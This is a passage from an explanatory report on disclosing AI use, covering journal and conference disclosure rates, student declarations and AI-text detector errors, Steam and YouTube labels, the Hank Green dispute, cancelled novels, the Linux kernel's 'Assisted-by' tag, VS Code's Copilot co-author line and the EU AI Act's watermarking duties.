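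They attribute the silence to unclear rules and to fear of how editors and reviewers would react, and call it a cautious approach. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejected that description in an interview for Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Glynn compared the silence to hiding a conflict of interest and said, "I would describe it as a lie." That word fits an author who knowingly ignores the rule better than one who never read it or thought it didn't cover grammar, but a missing sentence in the acknowledgments looks the same in all these cases. Glynn wants publishers to remove some of the ambiguity by ending exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

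### Asking authors at submission

A journal can also ask every author directly whether they used AI. Those who did must then either admit it or give a false answer, whereas they could easily overlook a rule on a web page.

The JAMA Network's medical journals have required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that the share of manuscripts declaring AI use at 13 of these journals rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. BMJ Group, another medical publisher, made disclosure mandatory in April 2024, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined the submissions that followed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found much higher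 rates at two computer science conferences, EMNLP, which covers language processing, and ICLR, which covers machine learning.

| Papers | Where authors disclose AI use | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in leading journals, published since 2023 | In the published text | 0.1% |
| 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | In answer to a required question at submission | 2.7% |
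| 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | In a required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | In the paper or on a submission checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | In a separate section, which the organisers encouraged | 64% |

Computer scientists work with AI models, probably use them more than doctors do, and have less reason to fear that a reviewer will object. The conference papers are also more recent than most of the others, and the first row counts only help with writing, while the other rows include uses such as data analysis. For these reasons, we can't conclude from the figures that computer scientists are more honest than doctors.

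JAMA Network Open allows a closer comparison because it has figures for both submissions and published articles. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submitted manuscripts, but Wolfrath and colleagues found only 15 published articles, or 0.2%, that acknowledged AI help with the writing. The 4.1% covers all kinds of AI use, and only about half of the uses declared across the JAMA Network were for language and editing, which would reduce it to roughly 2%. The published articles also go back to 2022, before the journal asked about AI, but even if all 15 appeared after it started asking, the published rate would be only about 0.4%. Editors may have rejected AI-assisted manuscripts more often, but it seems likely that many authors told the journal about AI help that its readers never heard about.

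Even direct questions probably miss most AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. The share of manuscripts with AI help could be lower than the surveys suggest, because they count people who use AI for any part of their work. But the manuscripts had almost nine authors on average, and help to any one of them should count, which raises the expected share. The person who fills in the form may not know whether the other authors used AI. Manuscripts with more authors were in fact slightly less likely to disclose AI use, much as single-author economics papers were more likely to.

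In a reply to a reader's letter, *Author AI Disclosure*, the JAMA researchers reported that the rate had since reached 6% and suggested that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask about AI, but warns that authors may not disclose it even when asked.

Some rules are also becoming bans. Under JAMA's August guidance, authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Perlis and colleagues found that authors were most willing to declare AI use in those formats, with odds 63% higher for letters than for research articles. Under a ban, disclosing AI use means admitting to a violation, as it did for the freelancers whose clients prohibited AI. Letter writers will therefore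 probably declare AI use less often, and editors won't be able to tell from that whether AI use has fallen too.

### What readers want disclosed and what authors disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi also found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, and that most of the 35 had borrowed theirs from one of four professional societies. None of the societies specified what details a disclosure should contain, and two said little more than that authors should disclose any use of AI.

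Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data for an experiment scored highest at 4.02. Proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54, writing code 2.96, and editing a paper for readability below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point if the AI had done most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by almost as much if the author had led the work and checked everything closely. Readers in Fang, Wen and Lee's experiment made the same distinction. The 109 were volunteers, many recruited through professional networks, and their answers varied widely, so the order of the tasks is more informative than the exact scores.

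Authors mostly disclose what these researchers least want to know about.

| AI use | Necessity rating (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR disclosures | Share of EMNLP disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

This doesn't show that authors hide the more serious uses. Most papers need editing and few need synthetic data, so editing would be the most commonly disclosed use even if everyone disclosed everything. Showing concealment would require knowing how many authors generated data with AI without disclosing it. But a high disclosure rate can mean little, since the 64% of ICLR submissions that disclosed AI use did so mainly for polishing English.

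The disclosures also leave out information that readers want. In the survey, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that respondents wanted least. Authors may include it to limit the damage from disclosing AI use, as freelancers do when they stress that AI only assisted them.

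Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that AI helped only with the language and that the authors take full responsibility. They found that the papers had no authors in common. A detector classed the statement as AI-generated, but a chatbot is unlikely to give 95 people identical paragraphs, so most of them probably copied it from a shared source. The 95 copies make up less than 1% of the disclosures at ICLR, but all of them complied with the policy without telling readers anything specific to the paper.

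One proposed remedy is a standard disclosure template and a list that sorts tasks into three classes. Disclosure would be mandatory for uses such as generating data or proposing hypotheses, recommended for uses such as coding, and optional for editing. Nearly all ICLR authors who disclosed AI use mentioned editing, which this proposal would let them omit.

### The dispute over JACC's policy

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) has made disclosure of AI writing help optional. The American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) gave JACC as an example of a journal that required authors to disclose AI use in writing. In 2026, JACC's editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, published an editorial explaining why the journal does not require disclosure. JACC is unusual in its field. *Exploring AI use policies in manuscript writing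 in cardiology and vascular journals* found AI policies at 170 of 213 journals, and He and Bu found only two journals of more than 5,000 that allowed AI without requiring disclosure.

Krumholz treats AI that helps with writing as a tool, and AI that helps conduct the research as a method, which authors must still report. Cademartiri agrees in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (2026), and argues that nobody can consistently separate minor editing from substantial rewriting. Cademartiri would rather have journals ask whether the references are real and whether the author stands behind every claim, because a fabricated reference is equally bad whether it came from ChatGPT or from an exhausted junior doctor.

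Cademartiri also points out that researchers who aren't native English speakers would have to label help that brings their prose up to a standard native speakers reach unaided. Mohapatra and Pruthi share this concern, since disclosing translation help can reveal that an author isn't a native speaker and invite bias. They propose hiding disclosures about language help from reviewers until the review is over, which would protect these authors while keeping the rule.

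Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, makes a fuller case against mandates. Reviewers have to check the evidence and references whether or not the author used AI, and a disclosure doesn't help them do it. The rules can't be enforced, because a detector can't reveal that someone got an argument from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence themselves. Honest authors therefore have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones can avoid this by not disclosing. Turner also expects the rules to become outdated. Nobody would now disclose a spellchecker, and AI help ranges in small steps from fixing a typo to shortening a sentence, reorganising a paragraph, suggesting an argument and generating a whole discussion section, so reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line.

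Turner also objects that disclosure makes reviewers suspicious before they have read the paper. He cites the experiments in which readers marked down creative writing, but concedes that they didn't involve peer review. Akpinar and colleagues' experiment with research abstracts is closer to peer review, and its readers preferred the AI-edited abstract when they knew which one it was. But authors may keep quiet even without proof of a penalty. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals don't say how they evaluate disclosures, so an author may fear that disclosing AI use will lower a well-polished manuscript's score. A journal could address that fear by telling authors and reviewers how it treats disclosures.

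The case for stricter rules comes partly from mathematics. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee that selected papers for SODA 2027, a top conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were easy to spot. The others took more work, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The conference requires reviewers to read only the first ten pages.

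Another group of authors admitted in their reply to reviewers that AI had generated their whole paper and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human reviewers and planned to train their system on the reviewers' comments.

SODA reviewers don't check everything, and with 50% more papers they can't. A detailed statement that AI produced the proofs in the second half of a paper would show them where to look. This undermines Turner's argument that disclosure is useless because reviewers must check everything anyway. Kretschmer therefore wants journals and conferences to urgently require detailed disclosures, and researchers to treat them as part of the work rather than a chore.

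But SODA already had a disclosure rule. Kretschmer calls it vague and full of loopholes. He says people who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. That supports Turner's view of who bears the burden. People who submit a paper they haven't read are unlikely to fill in a longer form truthfully. Requiring more detail would still help, because a specific false statement is easier to punish than a vague one. If authors later admit what they did, as that group did, the committee could reject the paper for the false disclosure alone.

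The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Krumholz would require a cardiologist who analysed data with AI to report it in the methods section, and Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents cared more about research design than about prose. Leung (2026), who argues for disclosure on behalf of a medical publisher in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, wants authors to treat AI like any other research instrument and name it in the methods. The two sides still disagree about help with the writing. JACC's distinction works well enough in medicine, where the data exist apart from the text. In mathematics the written proof is the result, so an author who asks AI to tidy a proof may be changing the research as well as the prose.

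### Declarations in coursework

Students have more to lose than authors, because a university may treat AI use as cheating. *Why Are We Asking Law Students to Disclose AI Use?* (Grace, 2026) cites a study at a British business school in which up to 74% of students did not comply with a rule that required them to declare AI use. In interviews, students said they didn't comply because they feared academic consequences, found the guidelines unclear, thought AI use should be private, saw teachers enforce the rule inconsistently, or knew that their classmates didn't comply. One said that declaring AI use "seems like a bit of a trap, like you're admitting to plagiarism".

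The 74% is the highest figure in the study, and it measures missing declarations, which aren't the same as hidden AI use. The student's fear of a trap makes sense, though. If students aren't sure that the course allows what they did, a declaration might be treated as compliance or as a confession, and they can avoid finding out which by not declaring. Students at the University of Chicago seem to have underreported their AI use even in a survey that didn't affect their marks.

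In August, MIT (2026) published a report on AI in teaching by a committee of students, faculty and staff. Students told the committee that AI rules were often confusing and differed widely between instructors. The committee advised against a single university-wide rule, since a poetry seminar and an architectural design lab need different ones. It recommended that every course post a clear policy and explain how it serves the course's goals. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) passed this advice on to teaching staff later that month. An explanation may help more than a rule alone, because it tells students which uses would defeat an assignment's purpose, and so which ones they can safely mention.

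### Detector errors

When students don't disclose AI use, instructors may turn to AI-text detectors. Even a detector that is seldom wrong can accuse many innocent students, because most essays in a class may be honest. Of the essays a detector flags:

**share wrongly flagged = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct flags)**

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which is close to its highest monthly rate on medical articles from before generative AI was common. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 18, so about 18% of the accused students are innocent. If only 20 are AI-written, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags about 20, so more than half of the accused are innocent. The result for a flagged essay looks similar in both cases, and the instructor doesn't know how many students used AI.

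The risk to each student also grows with every assignment. With a false alarm rate of only 1%, a student who hands in 40 honest assignments has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because someone whose natural style resembles AI text will be flagged repeatedly, while most classmates never will. The MIT committee warned that detectors may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers and neurodivergent students for AI text.

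Detectors also miss the kinds of AI help that students are most likely to have to disclose. The committee found that some were reasonably accurate on text that AI had written entirely, but were unlikely to detect that a student had used AI for an outline or to edit a section. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector failed to flag nine of the 15 medical articles whose authors had acknowledged AI help, perhaps because AI had contributed too little of the text. A student who wants to hide fully AI-written work can run it through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to remove the features detectors use to identify AI writing.

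The committee therefore recommended that instructors not rely on detectors. It expected detectors to improve, but thought that humanizers would improve in response, and that both sides would spend a lot of effort without benefiting anyone. Instructors also said that policing AI use was damaging their relationships with students, who feared false accusations. MIT's Committee on Discipline, which hears cases of serious misconduct, does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

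Instead, the committee suggested in-person exams, first drafts handwritten in class, regular meetings about work in progress, and software that records every version of a document. A version history would show, for example, if an essay that should have taken hours appeared within a few minutes. It is better evidence of how a student worked than a guess based on style, but it also lets the instructor inspect every draft.

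A truthful declaration can also protect the student or author who makes it. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if a detector flags the work, a disclosure made in advance can serve as evidence of how much AI the person used. In terms of the earlier model, this reduces the disadvantage of disclosing. But the declaration helps only if the person judging the case believes it, and a student who used no AI has nothing to declare.

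### Instructors' own AI use and the purpose of declarations

Students at MIT told the committee that they noticed when instructors used AI for slides, grading or feedback while restricting students' use of it, and saw this as a double standard. Some asked why they should come to class for an AI-generated lecture. The committee strongly recommended that instructors tell students how and why they are using AI whenever it generates a substantial part of the teaching material or is used in evaluating students' work.

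Instructors who follow this advice and disclose their AI use may lose some trust, as the professor who graded with AI did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. But MIT's students were already noticing when instructors used AI, and being found out usually damages trust more than disclosing does. The committee also hoped that instructors could set an example by being open. This is plausible, since students who see a teacher explain a sensible use of AI have less reason to think that declaring their own use is a trap.

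Grace questions whether declaring AI use teaches students anything beyond how to comply with the rules. If a student declares that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of an assignment, the instructor still doesn't know whether the student thought this was a good use of AI, how they checked the draft, or what they changed. The declaration may also give the student an excuse for mistakes that had nothing to do with AI.

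Universities give different reasons for their disclosure rules, and Grace shows that these reasons lead to different designs. Yeshiva University wants to build a habit of intellectual honesty. Mitchell Hamline School of Law wants to prepare students for the disclosures that lawyers increasingly have to make to courts and clients. Charles Cameron, a professor at Princeton, gives extra credit to students who show how they used AI, so that he can teach their methods to others. Professor Larry Catá Backer requires a complete record of prompts and responses, partly to make prohibited use harder to hide, so his students hand over material that he could use against them. A student who doesn't know which kind of rule applies may well assume it is like Backer's.

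If learning to use AI is part of the course, Grace recommends that instructors assign and grade a reflection in which students explain why they gave a task to AI, what they rejected or corrected, and how they checked the rest. There is still little evidence that this works. In a study of undergraduate chemistry and citizen science courses, students recorded their prompts and their reasons for using AI. The researchers judged the form promising but didn't test whether it led to lasting reflection. In a separate experiment, three short questions during a task made students less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. This result is more useful, but the questions worked by interrupting students while they were still deciding, whereas students write a declaration after they finish the work.

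Grace thinks instructors who allow AI for work where it has nothing to do with the lesson should explain why they require disclosure, or drop the requirement if they have no reason. Turner still requires it because he wants to know what his students practised and how they use AI. He trusts them to be honest, but after reading many of their disclosure statements, he has found that even an accurate one doesn't tell him whether the student learned anything.

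## Disclosure disputes in creative work, on platforms and in open-source software

Game developers and video makers declare their AI use to a platform, which turns the answer into a label that any customer can read, whereas a student's declaration goes to one instructor. The platform must decide which uses of AI to ask about, and it usually has only the creator's word to rely on.

### From the upload form to the label

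Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, has required AI disclosures since 2024, according to Slashdot's *Valve Has 'Significantly' Rewritten Steam's Rules*. Developers fill in a survey about each game, which includes a section on generative AI, according to Valve's documentation. They must describe any pre-generated content, meaning anything made with AI before release, and promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing. Valve evaluates this content before the game goes on sale. It can't inspect live-generated content, which an AI model produces during play, so developers must also explain their safeguards. Players can report problems from within the game, and Valve may remove a game whose developer fails to control its AI, according to Notebookcheck's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026). Customers see the disclosure on the game's store page.

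The definition in Valve's documentation is broad, covering "art/code/sound/etc" made with the help of AI tools. In January 2026, Simon Carless of the research firm GameDiscoverCo noticed that Valve had rewritten the form. Valve now acknowledges that many development environments have built-in AI, and PC Gamer reports that developers no longer need to disclose tools such as code helpers. According to GosuGamers, they must still declare AI-generated artwork, music, story text and translations that reach the player. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* describes a similar duty for content outside the game, such as marketing material.

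Valve has thus moved from asking how a game was made to asking what is in it. A developer who gets plot ideas from a chatbot but writes all the dialogue herself has nothing to declare, while one who ships a machine-translated menu must disclose it. Code is harder to classify because players don't see it, but it runs on their computers, and a security flaw in it could do more harm than an AI-painted loading screen.

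YouTube set a different rule when it announced its own label in March 2024. Creators had to declare material that a viewer could mistake for a real person, place or event. The label normally appeared in the video's expanded description, and on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health and elections. YouTube exempted scripts, ideas and captions, along with anything clearly unrealistic.

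| AI use | Steam's form since January 2026 | YouTube's rule as announced in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | Exempt | Exempt |
| Writing a script or dialogue | Declare | Exempt |
| Drawing an obviously fantastical scene | Declare | Exempt |
| Imitating a real person's voice | Declare | Declare |

YouTube's main concern was that viewers might mistake a fake event for a real one, so its 2024 rule let creators read out a script written entirely by a chatbot without labeling it. Steam's rule is more like an ingredients list, which matters to customers who would rather not pay for AI art even when nobody could mistake it for a photograph.

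### Stigma, thresholds and sales

In its revision, Valve accepted one of the main objections to labels, that AI is now in so many ordinary tools that nearly every developer would have to declare it. A label on every game would give customers no useful information. Critics objected to the narrower rule, and the headline of *Steam Quietly Changes AI Disclosure Rules* (Lynch, 2026) described the change as "Letting Developers Hide How Games Are Made". The rule does let developers hide their use of AI for code and brainstorming, but they must still disclose AI art.

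Another objection to disclosure is the stigma it can bring. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) argues that AI use has become a purity test in entertainment, one that can wreck careers and deals almost overnight and leaves no way to clear one's name. Readers rate creative writing lower when they think AI was involved, so creators have reason to fear a penalty. But customers who would pay less for AI work also have the strongest claim to know about it.

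A PCGamesN article argues for disclosure from the audience's side, using the example of *Arc Raiders*, a hugely successful game in which text-to-speech tools generate some of the characters' voice lines. The writer is unhappy about this but expects more of it, and so wants Steam to keep requiring disclosure. Voice actors and illustrators who work without AI also benefit from the rule, because they can charge for human work only if buyers can tell it apart. Steam labels AI content rather than human content, so these artists depend on buyers trusting that a game without a label contains no AI work. Every developer who leaves AI art undeclared weakens that trust.

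*Arc Raiders* succeeded with AI voices, so they needn't ruin a game's sales, but we can't tell whether it would have sold even better without them or without the disclosure. Comparing labelled games with unlabelled ones wouldn't settle this, because the labelled group contains only developers who used AI and disclosed it, while the unlabelled group mixes developers who used none with those who used it and didn't disclose it. If small studios with little money for artists use AI more, labelled games will also sell worse for reasons unrelated to the label. A store could get a much better answer by showing the label to a random half of a page's visitors and comparing purchases between the two halves. The laboratory studies of creative work are a poor substitute, because someone may think slightly less of a game and still buy it.

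### The Hank Green dispute

Hank Green has made YouTube videos for almost 20 years and co-created the educational channels SciShow and Crash Course. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) begins its account of the dispute with a video he posted on 22 July 2026. By the start of August, some viewers had seized on his phrase "I appreciate the pushback", which chatbots often produce when a user disagrees with them, and concluded that he was reading an AI-generated script.

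In a post on X that he later deleted, Green said he had used ChatGPT to research the script but had come up with the line himself on the spot, Fortune (2026) reported. He then wrote on Reddit that he used AI "to locate papers and other resources for learning about topics". Axios quoted his apology for "diluting myself in this way". Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, reproduced another Reddit comment, in which Green wrote that the dopamine he got from chatbots was unhealthy, that his use was "careless", and that it "has disconnected me from where people are on this". He added that neither his wife nor his brother John thought he had been healthy about it.

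On 27 August, after Green had answered the accusation, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, was still telling readers that he had left AI phrasing in a script. Scientific American reported instead that a chatbot had not produced the phrase, and that Green was troubled by his reliance on AI earlier in the process. This account rests on Green's word, and someone who had read out a chatbot's script might also admit only to the milder use. But the phrase is very weak evidence against him, because people said they appreciated pushback long before chatbots existed.

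After Green admitted using AI for research, the argument moved from the script to how he had prepared it. A critic at Pajiba gave him some credit for admitting it but thought trust was almost impossible to win back. The critic expected viewers to look back at two years of videos and wonder whether each small slip was a ChatGPT hallucination. Axios complained that people were treating a chatbot used to guide someone's thinking as if it had generated the whole work.

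Which of them is right depends on how Green used the chatbot's answers. If it gave him a list of papers and he read them, his videos were no more likely to contain invented facts than if he had used a search engine. If he relied on its summaries, the critic's worry is reasonable, because an error in the research would end up in the video even though Green wrote every sentence. The phrase "to locate papers" describes the first, safer practice. Some viewers may also object to the research use for reasons that correct facts wouldn't address, such as a dislike of AI companies or a feeling that they watch Green for his own curiosity.

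Axios concluded that disclosure and denial can both fail to protect a creator. Green spoke up only after viewers had accused him, and people tend to react worse to late disclosures than to early ones, so his case isn't a fair test of disclosure. YouTube's 2024 rule would not have prompted him to speak up sooner, because it exempted even fully AI-written scripts.

Plagiarism Today doubted that the affair would do much harm to Green's career, but thought creators should now avoid even the appearance of using AI. That advice is hard to follow when four ordinary words can raise suspicion. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many creators and their business partners are reconsidering their own AI use. Some may use less of it, and others may just become more careful about what they mention.

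### Two cancelled books

Book publishers have more at stake than a video maker's audience, because they pay in advance and need to own the rights to what they print. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and it got good early reviews and thousands of ratings on the website Goodreads. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, released it in Britain and planned an American edition for May 2026. By then, some readers had begun to suspect that AI was used. In March 2026, the New York Times presented Hachette with evidence that AI had generated the novel, and Hachette dropped the American edition a day later, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. It also stopped selling the British edition.

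According to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, which relies on the New York Times, Hachette investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. Readers' evidence was mostly about style. The Slop News, a minor website, describes a YouTube channel that counted hundreds of uses of the word "sharp" and pointed to repeated sentence patterns and to clean spelling combined with images that made no sense. It also passes on a report that Pangram, a detection company, judged 78% of the text to be AI-generated.

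None of this proves who used AI or how. The 78% is a detector's estimate of how much of the text looks machine-written, not the probability that Ballard cheated. An author who generated chapters and one whose editor ran her draft through a chatbot could get the same score. Hachette may have seen drafts or correspondence that settled the question, but its conclusion was a business decision, not a court's finding. The early reviews suggest that readers found little wrong with the book until someone raised the possibility of AI, as with the emails in Zhu and Molnar's experiments.

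The second case involved even less proof. Minotaur, part of the publisher Macmillan, cancelled a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel after detection tools raised suspicions, according to the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. The publisher couldn't verify that the manuscript was authentic and worried about copyright. In the United States, copyright covers what a human contributed to a work but not text that AI generated, so a publisher that can't tell them apart doesn't know how much of the text copyright covers. The author loses the contract whether or not the suspicion is correct. Dated drafts would help an honest novelist more than a signed statement, because a dishonest novelist could sign one too.

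### The Linux kernel's AI tag

Anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to open-source code. Contributors send in changes, called patches, and a much smaller group of maintainers reviews them. Once a maintainer accepts a patch, it enters the project's permanent history as a commit, with a message that explains it and names the people responsible. AI makes patches quicker to write, but maintainers still have to review them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* describes reviewers' time as scarce and says that knowing which parts of a contribution came from tools helps to protect it. The guidelines exempt spelling fixes and other trivial help.

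In 2026, developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced an "Assisted-by" tag. Contributors who had used an AI coding tool had to add the tag to the commit message, naming the tool and the model version, and leaving it out could count against the patch. On 1 July, the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) because naming products gave free advertising to the companies that sold them. The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement altogether, arguing that not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out in a reply on the developers' mailing list that the wider guidelines would still ask people to disclose AI-generated code.

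Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted the tag so that he would know someone had used AI and could review the patch accordingly. He didn't care if contributors made up the product name. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". Vlastimil Babka replied to a similar point by saying that nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor could just deny using AI. Stoakes (2026) took up that exchange. Jori Koolstra thought that reviewers needed to know what the AI had done more than whether someone had used it. In another message, someone asked how much help should trigger the tag, and contrasted a patch that AI wrote from a single prompt with one that a person had carefully reviewed.

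The short version won at first. Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, was nervous about adopting it without a consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches, so even an honest contributor's disclosure could be lost from the record. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, showed that an AI agent could easily add the kind of detail Koolstra wanted, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

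By October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming version carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that real AI use was much higher. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, while others left the tag out on purpose. If every tag is truthful, the chance that an untagged commit involved AI is:

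**AI share of untagged commits = (AI share of all commits − tagged share) ÷ (1 − tagged share)**

With about a tenth of commits tagged, if contributors used AI for 20% of all commits, they used it for about 11% of the untagged ones. If they used it for half of all commits, the untagged share rises to about 44%. A reviewer therefore learns something definite from seeing the tag but very little from its absence. This may be why Kroah-Hartman and Layton disagreed in July. Kroah-Hartman used the tag as a prompt to look harder at particular patches, which works even if many people omit it. Layton judged it as data about the whole project, and tags on a tenth of the commits were nearly useless for that purpose.

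Kroah-Hartman later changed his mind and supported removing the tag. The maintainers agreed to remove it at a summit in Prague on 8 October, and the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer contains the section on it. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a report of the summit quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, where it helps the reviewer but doesn't enter the code's permanent history. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore goes too far.

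LPAR objects that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI caused a defect. Most AI-assisted commits probably lacked the tag, so it was already a poor guide, but it did let researchers find some AI-assisted code and check how reliable it proved. They will now have to search old emails. LPAR also objects that if nobody can separate human code from AI code, Linux could lose its copyright protection in the United States, and with it the licence that obliges companies to share their changes. That seems exaggerated, because much of the kernel is older than these tools and adding AI code doesn't cancel the copyright in earlier human-written code. The tag also never identified which lines of a patch came from AI. For new code that is mostly AI-generated, however, the worry is the same as Minotaur's.

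### Bans, credit and responsibility

Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions because of poor quality and concerns about copyright and licensing. Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, adopted a written ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A ban gives reviewers a simple reason to reject an obviously machine-made patch, but like a client's ban, it also gives contributors who used AI carefully a reason not to disclose it.

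Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, ridiculed AI bans in October. Pinchart had argued for clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that developers might as well have to give up compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, to prove they understood their work. He expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument against judging competence by the tool, but it doesn't address Pinchart's case for clear expectations. Maintainers can allow AI and still want contributors to mention it, because reviewers with little time need to decide which patches to read most closely.

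Torvalds himself disclosed more than his argument required. The same week, he posted patches made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and explained that it had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and Torvalds handed the work to another developer. The disclosure did him little harm, since nobody doubts that he can program. A newcomer who sent the same patches with the same note could expect more skepticism.

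The kernel's remaining rule makes a human contributor responsible for AI-assisted code. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person must review everything the AI wrote. When an AI assistant finds a bug, the contributor must have it try to reproduce the bug and test the fix, and state plainly what it couldn't test. These requirements are easier to check than a claim about who typed the code, because a reviewer can run the test. They don't reduce the number of patches awaiting review, and Posch reports that the kernel's developers have also begun using AI models to help review patches.

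### Credit that software adds by itself

If contributors forget or refuse to credit AI, their tools could add the credit automatically. Microsoft tried this in VS Code, a widely used code editor. On 16 April 2026, its developers changed a default setting so that the editor credited Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as co-author of every commit that involved AI, even if Copilot had only completed a line. They didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to It's FOSS. A bug also caused VS Code to credit Copilot when users had switched off the editor's AI features, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*.

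Users were furious. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from the comment of one user, who wrote that the line could make it look as if they used an AI tool their company hadn't approved. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer who had approved the change, accepted the blame and promised to restore the old default. He attributed the reversal to the bug, which testers had caught before release, rather than to the anger.

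The bug and the default setting are separate problems. Microsoft could fix the false credits by recording AI use accurately, which would make the line more reliable than a tag that contributors add from memory. The user who feared for people's jobs would still have objected, because they never wanted such a line in any commit. Someone who does use an unapproved assistant has more reason to object to an accurate record than to a faulty one, because a faulty record is easier to deny.

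## Watermarks in AI-written text and the users who objected

Readers can't see a text watermark, unlike a line in a commit that credits Copilot. In 2026, European law began to require machine-readable marks in AI output, and AI companies turned to watermarks for text, but some of their customers objected.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own names, from deployers, which use those systems professionally. Anthropic is a provider, and a newspaper that drafts articles with Claude is a deployer. Article 50 sets out what each must disclose. The Act also binds providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there.

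The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes two duties for providers. They must let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and they must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the law as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

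Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy this duty, because people must be able to see the label without a tool. Deployers must also tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to categorise people by biometric traits.

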